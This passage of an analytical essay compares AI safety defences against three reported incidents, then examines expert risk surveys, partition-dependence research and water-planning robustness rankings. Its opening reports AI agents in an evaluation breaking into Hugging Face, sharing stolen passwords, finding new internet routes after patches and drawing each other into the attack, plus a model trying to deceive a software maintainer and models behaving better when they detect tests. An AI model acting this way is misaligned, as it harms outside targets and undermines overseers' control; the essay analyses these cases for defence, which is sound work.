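Both tests followed the common practice of switching safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Other evaluators might well have made the same choice, which is some reason to think the cause is structural.

The events at OpenAI are mixed evidence. A different decision by the staff on call on 27 June might have ended that run, as someone who thinks in terms of accidents would expect. But when the security team intervened a week later, the agents were communicating again within days. Neither OpenAI nor AISI says that competition or deadlines influenced its decisions. This is weak evidence that those pressures had no influence, because an organisation investigating itself may not look hard for them.

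METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents like these and have the worst ones investigated in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind the agents' behaviour and how training produced them. Such investigations would help to separate misalignment from mistakes, but would reveal less about why companies run the tests as they do.

### Six defences and three attacks

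The table shows how six kinds of defence bore on each attack.

| Defence | Spying campaign | Hugging Face break-in | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Probably relevant, since the hackers exploited flaws, but Anthropic reports no test of this | Closed the flaws after the agents had used them | Little bearing on the main attempt, which relied on persuading a person |
| Limiting network access | May have helped at some targets, but Anthropic reports no evidence | OpenAI's limits failed, and it has since tightened them | Would have prevented the contact with outsiders, but AISI had allowed internet access |
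| Banning accounts | Cut off the accounts that Anthropic found | No customer to ban, so OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the model away | Limited value, since the agent created several accounts |
| Refusal training and filters | Failed at first, because the hackers deceived Claude | Filters were off, though some agents refused anyway | Filters were off, and Mythos 5's training did not stop it |
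| Watching for unusual activity | Revealed the campaign, but only after it was under way | Revealed the break-in to Hugging Face, while OpenAI did not act fully on earlier alerts | Revealed the activity on its fourth day, and AISI stopped it within an hour |
| Changes to training | Anthropic reports no test | OpenAI is making changes but has not shown that they would have prevented the attack | Newer Claude models attacked less in replays, but more often said they were being tested |

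Patching has the clearest limits. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. Still, each repair also protects other people who use the same software. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the supplier's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

OpenAI later tested some of the missing safeguards and found that the instructions and supporting software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. If every agent had decided independently, a hundredfold reduction would have turned 700 attackers into about 7. That might still have been enough, since a single agent found the first 14 Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest. But the agents also drew each other into the attack, so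 even a group of 7 might not have formed. The result therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI says the filters in its products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack, so the filters would probably have blocked legitimate attempts too. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's full ability needs a defence that can distinguish authorised from unauthorised hacking.

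Monitoring an agent's written reasoning might do this better. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this type of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

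The evidence on training is mostly about what went wrong. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating increased during the run, and that training had rewarded some of it. This is a good reason to change the training, but it doesn't show how well the changes will work. AISI's result with newer Claude models is more direct evidence. Even so, if a model behaves better partly because it detects signs of a test, it might behave worse when it doesn't detect them.

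Three incidents are too few to rank these defences, and they aren't a random sample, because they became public only after somebody noticed them and chose to disclose them. Monitoring therefore looks successful almost by default, since nobody can report an attack that all the monitors missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI looked for some of these missed attacks by scanning about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour.

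Both attacks that AI agents began on their own happened in tests with safeguards switched off, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks would occur in ordinary use. The test conditions are closer to ordinary use for some customers than for others. iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety filters built into the more widely available Fable 5.

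The outside inquiry at OpenAI had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and concentrated on one week of the agents' activity. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### Defences at the target and at the developer

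When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had already closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. It did not know who was responsible or which model the agents ran on, so its response can't have depended on whether the agents were working for a criminal or acting unasked. The software maintainer in the UK case could likewise reject malicious code without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

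This is good evidence that defences at the target can apply equally to attacks by people and by AI agents, but it doesn't show that they are strong. Hugging Face contained the break-in but did not prevent it. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets. That doesn't show that most targets successfully defended themselves, because Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude but not everything that happened on the targets' systems.

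The attackers also differed in ability. The 2025 hackers used an older model and had to approve its main steps, whereas hundreds of agents with enormous amounts of computing power worked together to attack Hugging Face. That difference alone might make the agents harder to stop. OpenAI expects human attackers to adopt similar groups of agents, and there is no obvious reason why Hugging Face's repairs would work less well against those attacks.

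A developer's defences depend much more on who or what started the attack, because a developer can try to influence that person or model, while a target has to deal only with the means of attack. Account bans worked against the spies because they needed access to Anthropic's service, but OpenAI's agents were already inside the company and had no account to ban. Conversely, training a model not to cheat on impossible tasks might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have done little about the spies, whose instructions Claude was mostly following.

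A developer's monitoring might cover both human and AI attackers, but only those that use its models. Anthropic's monitoring revealed the human campaign, and OpenAI's tests suggest that monitoring could have revealed the agents' plans as well. But Anthropic had to recognise suspicious patterns among its customers, while OpenAI had to read the reasoning of models in its own tests. Neither company can monitor somebody who runs another developer's model on private computers.

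On a list that sorts risks by origin, patching and intruder detection would count twice, because they work against both people and AI agents, while account bans would count only once. But all three deal mainly with cyberattacks, and that category is itself broad. Patching closed the flaws that let agents into Hugging Face. In the UK test, careful human review stopped the agent's attempt to deceive a maintainer, which patching would not have done.

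A developer's safeguards against misuse by people can also obstruct a target's defence against misaligned agents, as happened at Hugging Face. The company wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own computers instead, and finished in hours what would normally take days. A smaller organisation without such a model ready might have lost time.

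Knowing where an attack comes from matters more for ending it than for keeping the attacker out. Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing this, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems as late as 19 July. Once OpenAI had identified the agents, it could stop the tests and restrict access to the research model. Anthropic could cut off the spies' access to Claude, but it could not stop them from continuing with another model or doing the work themselves.

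## Expert ratings of safety measures and the effect of category lists

Because there have been few real incidents, claims that a measure is robust often rely on expert judgement. The experts usually answer questions about a list of risks that somebody else drew up, and partition dependence could influence their answers.

### Two European lists and a set of dimensions

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts about a separate list of four, taken from the AI Act, the law that the code helps companies follow. The table pairs the closest risks from the two lists.

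| Code of practice | Expert survey |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | The same, plus other serious risks to public health and safety |
| Cyber offence | Disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack |
| Harmful manipulation | Negative effects on democratic processes |
| Loss of control | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Harmful bias and discrimination |

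Research on keeping AI systems under control could therefore count as helping in a category of its own under the code but not in the survey, while a method of removing bias from a model could do so in the survey but not under the code.

Other lists differ more. Chin describes one that sorts dangerous AI by whether the problem arises before or after deployment, and another that sorts catastrophes by whether they happen in one decisive event or build up gradually. A Chinese framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in how people apply it.

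Chin instead proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions. The table shows four of them. The other three are whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, whether the harm spills over to outsiders, and whether the harm is a direct or a secondary effect.

| Risk | Intent | Source | Agents involved | Path to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Intentional | Humans | One | Linear |
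| Cyber offence | Intentional | Variable | One | Linear |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | AI | One | Linear |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Variable | Several | Non-linear |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Linear |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Non-linear |

Chin then attaches safety measures to the descriptions instead of the risks. For example, customer identity checks go with intentional harm, and analysis of what caused a failure goes with unintentional harm. This makes it easier to see why a measure applies to several risks, and describing a newly recognised risk immediately gives a list of candidate measures.

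Customer checks apply to two of the six risks, or three if loss of control begins with a malicious user. But Chin chose three of the six partly because their descriptions differed from the others, so the fraction is a poor measure of how much danger the checks would remove.

The descriptions can also hide overlaps. In Chin's example of sudden loss of control, an AI creates biological weapons, but measures that would make a pandemic less likely or less severe are listed under biological risk.

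### A survey of 27 measures

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to take a survey, and 76 completed it. They specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination and bias. For each of 27 measures, they saw a table of the four risks and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce each one. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Later, the experts chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

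Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures. For each one, more than 40% of the experts included it in their ten, and more than half agreed that it would work against each of the four risks. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement for each measure across the four risks.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
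| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Independent audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Company structures for managing risk, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
| Limits on risk or ability that halt work if a model crosses them | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

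Incident reporting ranks first by both its worst and its best result. Whistleblower protection ranks third by its worst result but last by its best, while filtering is joint last by its worst and fourth by its best. A cautious planner would prefer whistleblower protection, and someone worried mainly about one risk might prefer filtering. How many measures count as robust also depends on the threshold. All eight pass in every category at 50%, five at 60% and two at 70%.

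Most of the eight measures are ways of finding problems or making companies respond to them. Such procedures may plausibly help with many risks, because an auditor can look for bias as well as dangerous biological knowledge. The experts' comments also suggest that they thought about each risk separately. Several expected "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a model, to work better against biological or cyber threats than against bias. They thought emergency drills suited sudden crises better than slow damage to democracy.

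The percentages are the shares of experts who agreed, not estimates of how much harm a measure would prevent. For example, 90% might agree that incident reporting would help a little, while 60% might agree that filtering would help a lot. The survey therefore can't provide the share of loss each measure would remove, which is needed to calculate their total effect. Also, an audit prevents harm only if somebody acts on its findings, but the experts were instructed to assume that everything would go well.

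The sample has weaknesses too. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, and another 29 people started the survey but didn't finish. The experts answered in August 2024, when the models in question included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They might answer differently now that AI agents have broken into a company's systems without being asked to.

### What a fixed list leaves out

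Everyone in the survey saw the same four risks, so the results can't show how the ratings would change with a different list. The most obvious gap in the list is loss of control, since 38% of the respondents were AI safety specialists. One of the 27 measures was to restrict risky abilities, such as an AI's ability to set itself new goals. An expert who valued this mainly as protection against misaligned AI had no risk category in which to record that view.

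Some respondents wanted more specific threats, such as a government using AI to develop a new pathogen or a small group retraining a model for malicious purposes. They were asking for the attacker's origin and ability, which the four categories do not specify. One expert might therefore rate customer checks against a lone terrorist and another against a government, and their answers would be counted in the same percentage.

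Uuk and colleagues also ran a preliminary survey that did not divide the risks into categories. Fifteen people at a conference rated 37 measures by how well each would reduce "systemic risks" as a whole over the next five years. The top five included limits that halt development and a commitment to devote more staff to safety. The staffing commitment was not on the later list of eight. Incident reporting, which came first in the main survey, was not in the preliminary top five.

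It is unclear whether the four categories caused this change, because much else changed too. Different people answered, the scale was different, and the main survey combined incident reporting with sharing security information, which had been a separate measure. The first round also had only 15 people, so chance could explain much of the change.

### Two possibilities or seven

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) tested the effect of categories more directly in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. Someone with no other information might start from 1/2 for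 the first question and 1/7 for the second.

In a group of three such questions, 49% of answers to the many-possibility wording matched the equal share it suggested, such as 1/7 for Sunday, compared with 19% of answers to the two-possibility wording. To check whether the many-possibility wording makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich also asked whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday. Five days out of seven is more than half, so thinking of seven days should raise this estimate. The average estimate rose from 61% to 72%.

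The effect remained when people had some relevant information. Participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and learned that the company would hire 10 of 100 applicants. The median estimate of the applicant's chance of being hired was 40% with the two-possibility wording and 23% with the other wording.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans after publishing their plan. Each effect size in the table is the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The original effect size for the first three questions is an estimate for all three together.

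| Event | Median, two possibilities | Median, many possibilities | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 24% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title against six other teams | 20% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
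| The applicant gets the job | 70% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The difference for IBM was not statistically reliable, and the lacrosse result passed one of the two main tests but not the other. Ding and Feldman also repeated a 2003 experiment in which people chose between a guaranteed payment and a larger one that depended on a share price. In the original, 23% took the gamble with the two-possibility wording and 11% with the other wording. In the new experiment the figures were 21% and 24%, which is no real difference.

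Both failures involved share prices, so the effect may be weaker in financial decisions. Another possible reason for the gamble's failure is that some people in the original study received real money according to their choice, and nobody in the new one did.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four original studies held up. One of those three contained the first three questions in the table, and they decided only after seeing the data that two of the three questions were enough to count it as a success. If they had required all three, the overall result would have been mixed by their own rule. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, part of a database of replications, also lists the result as mixed. The disagreement is more about how to label the result than about the evidence. The effect seems real for several kinds of question,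 but it is usually smaller than the first experiments suggested.

### From weather forecasts to estimates of risk

Risk analysts often give an expert a complete list of possible events and ask for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that this pulls the estimates towards equal probabilities. They suggest that people begin by treating every listed event as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know.

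A list might also change people's estimates for better reasons. Someone who sees "biological misuse" on its own line could reasonably infer that whoever wrote the list considers it important, or could remember a danger they had forgotten. Fox and Clemen considered such explanations, along with confusion about what the categories meant, and concluded that these could not fully account for the effect.

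A simple formula shows how the pull could work:

stated probability = (1 − *a*) × the expert's own belief + *a* × equal share

Here *a* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses a more elaborate weighted average of this type to estimate and correct the bias. Its model also includes the influence of a person's previous answers, which matters for long online surveys.

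Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe caused by AI would have a 30% chance of coming from misuse, 50% from misalignment and 20% from structural causes. With three categories and *a* at 0.3, the expert would state 31%, 45% and 24%. If the list splits misuse into biological and cyber, each believed to be 15% likely, the expert would state 18% for each. Misuse would then total 36%, with 42.5% for misalignment and 21.5% for structural causes. The stated probability of misuse rises by five percentage points even though the expert's beliefs are the same.

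Fox and Clemen found a weaker bias among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. These experts specialized in making estimates and did not necessarily know much about the events they were estimating. AI risk experts know their subject, but they have never observed an AI catastrophe and can't check their estimates against past results as weather forecasters can, so it would be unwise to assume they are immune to the bias.

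### How categories affect budgets

People also tend to spread money across whatever categories they see. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) tested this by asking Duke University students to divide financial aid among families in different income brackets, and other participants to divide money among charities or choose wines from a list. The grouping of the options affected their choices, though less so among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences.

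Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the experiments online with 607 Americans. The effect on student aid was 2.12 standard deviations, which is still very large but smaller than the original 3.54, and the effect on charities was 0.43, compared with 1.34 originally. Grouping again affected wine choices, but people with more experience of wine were no less susceptible. This casts some doubt on the idea that expertise protects people from the effect, although the original study measured expertise by how much wine people bought.

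The student aid result may not carry over to real budgets, because a funder with a strategy has more reason to depart from an even split than people with no opinion about the question. Before Li collected any data, the reviewer Leonardo Cohen argued in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) that Duke students might care how their own university distributed aid, while many people online might never have heard of Duke. He also thought the statistical test might explain the very large original effect.

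Not every version of the effect is reliable. In one of the original experiments, people chose sweets from bowls and tended to take some from each bowl. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) tried this design three times in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* and found that the grouping did not reliably affect people's choices, though they did not dispute the wider phenomenon. But Ding and Feldman cite a hiring study in which even experienced human resources professionals showed the effect. When a list grouped applicants by gender, nationality or university, the professionals chose people who varied more in that attribute.

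A funder with $60 million for AI safety could make the same mistake. The table shows an even split, first over three categories and then over four, with misuse divided into biological and cyber. It also shows a funder whose ideal split is 30%, 50% and 20%, but who moves partway towards equal shares, like the expert in the earlier example.

| Budget in millions of dollars | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk |
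|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Even split, three categories | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Even split, four categories | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Partial pull, three categories | 18.6 | 27 | 14.4 |
| Partial pull, four categories | 21.6 | 25.5 | 12.9 |

With an even split, dividing the misuse category moves $10 million to it and cuts spending on misalignment by a quarter, even though nobody has learned anything new about either risk. With the partial pull, it moves $3 million. Dividing misalignment instead, for example into AI systems that deceive their developers and systems that misunderstand them, would move money from misuse to misalignment.

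The budget for a particular measure can change even more. Suppose a funder spends biological-misuse money on masks and air filters. With four categories and an even split, masks and filters get $15 million. With three, the manager of the $20 million misuse budget might split it equally between biological and cyber defences, leaving $10 million for masks and filters. If the funder sorts risks by means, into pathogens, cyberattacks and structural harm, masks and filters could get the full $20 million for pathogens, and alignment work would have no separate budget.

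Deciding in stages can reduce the problem. If the funder first divides the money among the three broad categories and then divides the misuse budget, splitting misuse further won't reduce the money for misalignment. But the first division still depends on which broad categories the funder chose. Cohen also warned that people asked to allocate 100% at each stage may not realise that the second 100% is only part of the first, so a survey should state the amounts in dollars.

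Splitting money evenly across risks is sensible if a funder has no idea which risk matters most and the first million dollars spent on each does more good than the tenth. But the funder still has to decide how to divide the risks before splitting the money. The funder could instead compare what an extra million would achieve in each scenario, which doesn't require grouping the scenarios.

### An experiment on AI risk experts

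None of these studies varied the categories shown to experts on AI risk. Uuk and colleagues gave everyone the same categories, while the psychologists varied the categories but asked about weather, jobs, student aid and wine. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* comes a little closer. One author classified 3,555 papers on AI ethics and safety twice, once with categories from each paper's own field and once with a combined list, in shuffled order. But this was only one person, who decided what the papers were about and did not judge how likely a risk was or how well a measure would work.

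The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would give every expert the same scenarios, such as a terrorist releasing a pathogen, a misaligned AI releasing one, and each of them launching a cyberattack. They would randomly assign the experts to see those scenarios grouped by origin, grouped by means, or combined under one heading. Because all the experts would read the same descriptions, those who saw more headings would not be reminded of dangers the others had forgotten.

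The experts would estimate the probability of each category, divide a fixed budget, say which measures they considered robust, and estimate what share of the loss each measure would remove in each scenario. The scenario estimates would show where any disagreement came from. If they were the same in every group but the claims of robustness differed, the categories would have changed only the counting. If the scenario estimates differed too, the categories would have changed what experts thought the measures could do.

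Researchers could also estimate the strength of the pull by varying the number of categories. Splitting misuse in two raises its equal share from one-third to one-half, a difference of one-sixth. In the earlier example, the stated probability of misuse rose from 31% to 36%. Dividing this five-point rise by one-sixth gives 30%, the pull assumed at the start. Researchers could then subtract the pull's effect from the experts' answers, if the simple formula described the experts' behaviour reasonably well.

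Finding enough experts would be harder. Ding and Feldman calculated that about 600 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. With 76 people in two groups, the effect would have to be about 0.76 for the same chance of detection, which is larger than any effect they found for probability estimates. A survey the size of Uuk and colleagues' could therefore easily miss a real effect on experts' probability estimates. It would be more likely to detect an effect on the budget question if experts behaved even somewhat like the people dividing student aid. Researchers could also show each expert two lists some weeks apart, which would require fewer people, though some might remember their first answers and try to be consistent.

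## Robustness rankings in water planning

Water planners have measured a related effect, using computer models instead of experts. A city deciding whether to build a reservoir can't know how much rain will fall over the next 50 years, and scientists don't agree on the probabilities. Planners therefore simulate each plan in many possible futures and rank the plans by how well they hold up. They can repeat the calculation with other futures, or another definition of robustness, to see whether the ranking changes.

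### How planners score a plan

In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation, a US agency that manages dams on the Colorado River, published a draft comparison of new rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the river's main reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes the method. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, which means that nobody can agree on the probabilities.)

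The agency started with five sets of rules and a baseline that continued current practice. It combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs to make 1,200 futures. It simulated every option in each future from 2027 to 2060. It then chose goals, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, which is 10 feet above the level at which water deliveries and hydropower suffer badly. An option's robustness for each goal was the percentage of futures in which it met that goal, and the option with the highest percentage ranked first.

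Planners can also rank plans by their average, worst or best result, or by their largest regret. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. Several of these measures resemble the category count, worst-category score and total effect, but planners apply them to individual futures rather than categories.

The top-ranked plan may still be a poor one. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Executive Summary* (2026) of its final statement, even large and unprecedented cuts in water deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures.

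### Changing the futures

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) tested how much robustness results depend on which futures planners choose. They used the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case in which a town releases pollution into a lake. Each plan sets a limit on industrial pollution for each year of a century. Stricter limits keep the lake cleaner but cost money. Each future is a set of values for five uncertain quantities, such as how much pollution arrives naturally and how quickly the lake removes it.

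They simulated 4,611 plans in 18,000 futures, which they divided into 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures. Some sets clustered around four very different futures, as is common in climate change studies. Others covered the whole plausible range evenly, or ran from the best conditions to the worst. For each set, they scored every plan with 11 robustness measures on three outcomes: the highest phosphorus level, the share of time the lake stayed below a critical pollution threshold, and economic benefit.

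The scores often differed by more than 10% depending on the method of choosing futures. The clustered sets gave the most unusual scores because they missed some conditions altogether. Scores for economic benefit varied less than those for pollution, because economic benefit changes smoothly from one future to the next, whereas a small change in conditions can push the lake past its threshold. The number of futures in a set mattered much less than which conditions they covered.

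The rankings mostly stayed similar across the sets of futures. McPhail and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if every pair of plans is in the same order under two sets of futures and −1 if every pair is reversed. Without ties, a value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs keep their order. Most values showed moderate to high agreement, so a plan that beat another in one set of futures usually beat it in the others, even though both plans' scores had changed.

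Most of the exceptions involved measures of how spread out a plan's results are. Another exception was the best-case measure when applied to the share of time below the pollution threshold. Almost every plan tied at 100% in its best future, so a drop to 99% for a single plan could make the rankings look very different.

This is good evidence that scores can be fragile while rankings are stable, but there are two reasons not to expect the same stability everywhere. First, Kendall's statistic covers all pairs of plans, but a planner cares mostly about which plan ranks first. With 100 plans there are 4,950 pairs, so swapping only the best two would leave the statistic above 0.999. Second, the plans were very similar, since all of them limited the same pollution, and McPhail and colleagues ranked them on one outcome at a time. A stricter limit probably means less phosphorus in almost any future.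 They say their specific results are likely to apply only to this case.

### Changing the definition of robustness

Two years earlier, *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) had kept the futures fixed and changed the robustness measure. It studied the water supply of Adelaide in Australia, Lake Como in Italy, and the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta. The table shows how often two measures put a pair of plans in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half the pairs.

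| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best case and worst case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

"Peakedness" describes the shape of a plan's spread of results and has little to do with how good those results are, so its disagreement with the average is expected. McPhail and colleagues break each measure into three steps: converting the results (into regret, for example), choosing which futures to include, and combining the results for those futures into one number. Measures that combined the results in similar ways usually agreed. The choice of futures also mattered, which is why the best-case and worst-case measures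 disagreed so often at Adelaide and Lake Como.

The 41% for Adelaide arose because many of the plans did not meet demand in a single year of their worst futures, so they all scored zero and the worst-case measure could not separate them. In the earlier worked example, biodefence and alignment work tied at zero in the same way on the worst-category score. A cautious planner who relies on the worst case may learn only that every option has a gap.

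Other choices can change which plan ranks first. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) studied water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. They varied how planners find possible plans, sample futures, measure robustness and identify the most important uncertainties. These choices led to substantially different plans. The definition of robustness was only one of the four choices, so the differences can't all be attributed to it, but Herman and colleagues concluded that some common definitions have undesirable effects on rankings. They recommend asking the people affected to set several minimum requirements and counting how often a plan meets them. They also recommend searching widely for plans instead of comparing a few chosen in advance.

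Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, varied the robustness measure, the futures and the search method together for Lake Como and a hypothetical dam on the Adelaide River in northern Australia. For each case, they used a set of fairly similar futures from the 2030s and a more diverse set from the 2080s. One search method found the best plans for each future separately and then tested them in the others. The second method searched directly for plans with the best robustness scores.

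The two methods gave similar results when the futures were similar, but searching directly for robustness generally produced more consistent plans when the futures were diverse. This involved trade-offs at Lake Como, where it made protection against floods and very low water more robust but downstream supplies less robust.

One measure that Huang and colleagues tried adds up how far the worse half of a plan's results fall below the plan's median. When they searched directly for plans that scored well on it, the plans they found for the Australian dam failed to meet demand nearly all the time. These plans scored well because their results hardly varied. By the same standard, a safety measure that did nothing against any threat would be perfectly robust. A definition of robustness as consistency therefore also needs to include a minimum level of performance.

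### When a ranking survives

An invented example shows why scores can change while a ranking stays the same. Suppose three plans succeed in the following percentages of mild and dry futures.

| Plan | Mild futures | Dry futures | Score if 50% of futures are dry | Score if 80% are dry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 55% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 65% | 62% |

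Adding dry futures lowers all three scores. Plan A still beats plan B in any mix of mild and dry futures, because it does better in both. Plan C does worse than A in mild futures but better in dry ones, so it overtakes A once more than two-thirds of the futures are dry.

McPhail and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if one plan does better than another in every future, any robustness measure will rank the two the same way. This is true of the average, the best and worst cases, the largest regret and the percentage of futures that meet a goal, apart from possible ties. It is false for measures of consistency, as the plans that reliably ran short of water show.

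If neither plan is better in every future, the ranking depends on whether one of them does better in the new futures. In an airport-planning experiment that McPhail and colleagues describe, a fixed plan beat an adaptable one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but lost to it when the range was wide. Presumably the adaptable plan's flexibility helped little unless demand changed unexpectedly.

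Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, also found that rankings changed with the choice of futures. They ranked water users in the Colorado River Basin, rather than plans, by how well each could withstand changes in the river's flow. They compared four sets of futures, based on recent history, climate projections, reconstructions of the distant past, and a broad range covering all of these. Hundreds of users with varying legal rights compete for the water, so perhaps few of them are better placed than their neighbours in every future.

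In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) studied reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. They found that the best plans differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios, and warned that a minority of unfavourable scenarios may strongly influence which plans look robust. This influence matters most when planners disagree about whether those scenarios are credible.

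The choice of futures therefore works much like a choice of weights. The Bureau of Reclamation counts each future equally, so including more droughts gives drought more influence. According to its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the agency took 50 of its 400 flow sequences from a set based on a severe sixteenth-century drought. It also removed 996 very wet sequences from another source before sampling from the rest, because it doubted the high flows and didn't want them to make the final set wetter. These decisions were reasonable, and the agency does not treat its percentages as probabilities. But different decisions would produce different percentages and might change which option ranks first.

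### How far the comparison with AI risk goes

None of these studies directly tests the effect of categories. Choosing futures changes which cases are considered, whereas dividing AI risks by origin or by means regroups the same risks.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) sorts results into five flow categories, from critically dry to wet, to show how the reservoirs respond to different conditions. But it calculates robustness from all 1,200 futures, so the categories don't affect the scores. If the agency had instead counted the categories in which each plan worked, a plan that worked only in average, moderately wet and wet conditions would have scored 3 out of 5. Merging the two wet categories would have lowered its score to 2 out of 4.

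The stable rankings in the Lake Problem are therefore no evidence that rankings of AI safety measures would stay the same if the risk categories changed. They are only weak evidence that such rankings would stay the same if the scenarios changed, because safety measures differ from each other much more than pollution limits do.

Water planners also have better information than AI strategists. Reclamation can compare its futures with river flows going back to 1906, and the model of the Waas comes from more detailed models that researchers have validated. Nobody can similarly check an estimate of how much of the loss from a misaligned AI a mask would prevent. Planners can also space their scenarios evenly between a very dry river and a very wet one. There is no similar scale from a terrorist with a pathogen to a gradual loss of human control, so an AI strategist can't easily tell whether a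 list of scenarios has a gap.

Droughts also don't respond to defences such as reservoirs, so planners can test every plan against the same futures. Attackers may respond to a safety measure by switching to other weapons, so the measure can change the futures it will face. People can complicate water planning too, and Reclamation tested its rules with six assumptions about demand in the upper part of the basin. But it set those assumptions in advance and did not change them in response to the rules.

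The result about plans that are better everywhere does carry over to safety measures. Suppose one measure removes at least as large a share of the loss as another in every scenario, after allowing for attackers who switch. A category's score is a weighted average of these shares, so the first measure will score at least as high in every category, whatever the categories are. It therefore can't do worse on the category count, the worst-category score or the total effect. A good respirator might beat a poor one in this way. The ranking of biodefence and alignment work may depend on the categories, because each is better against some threats.

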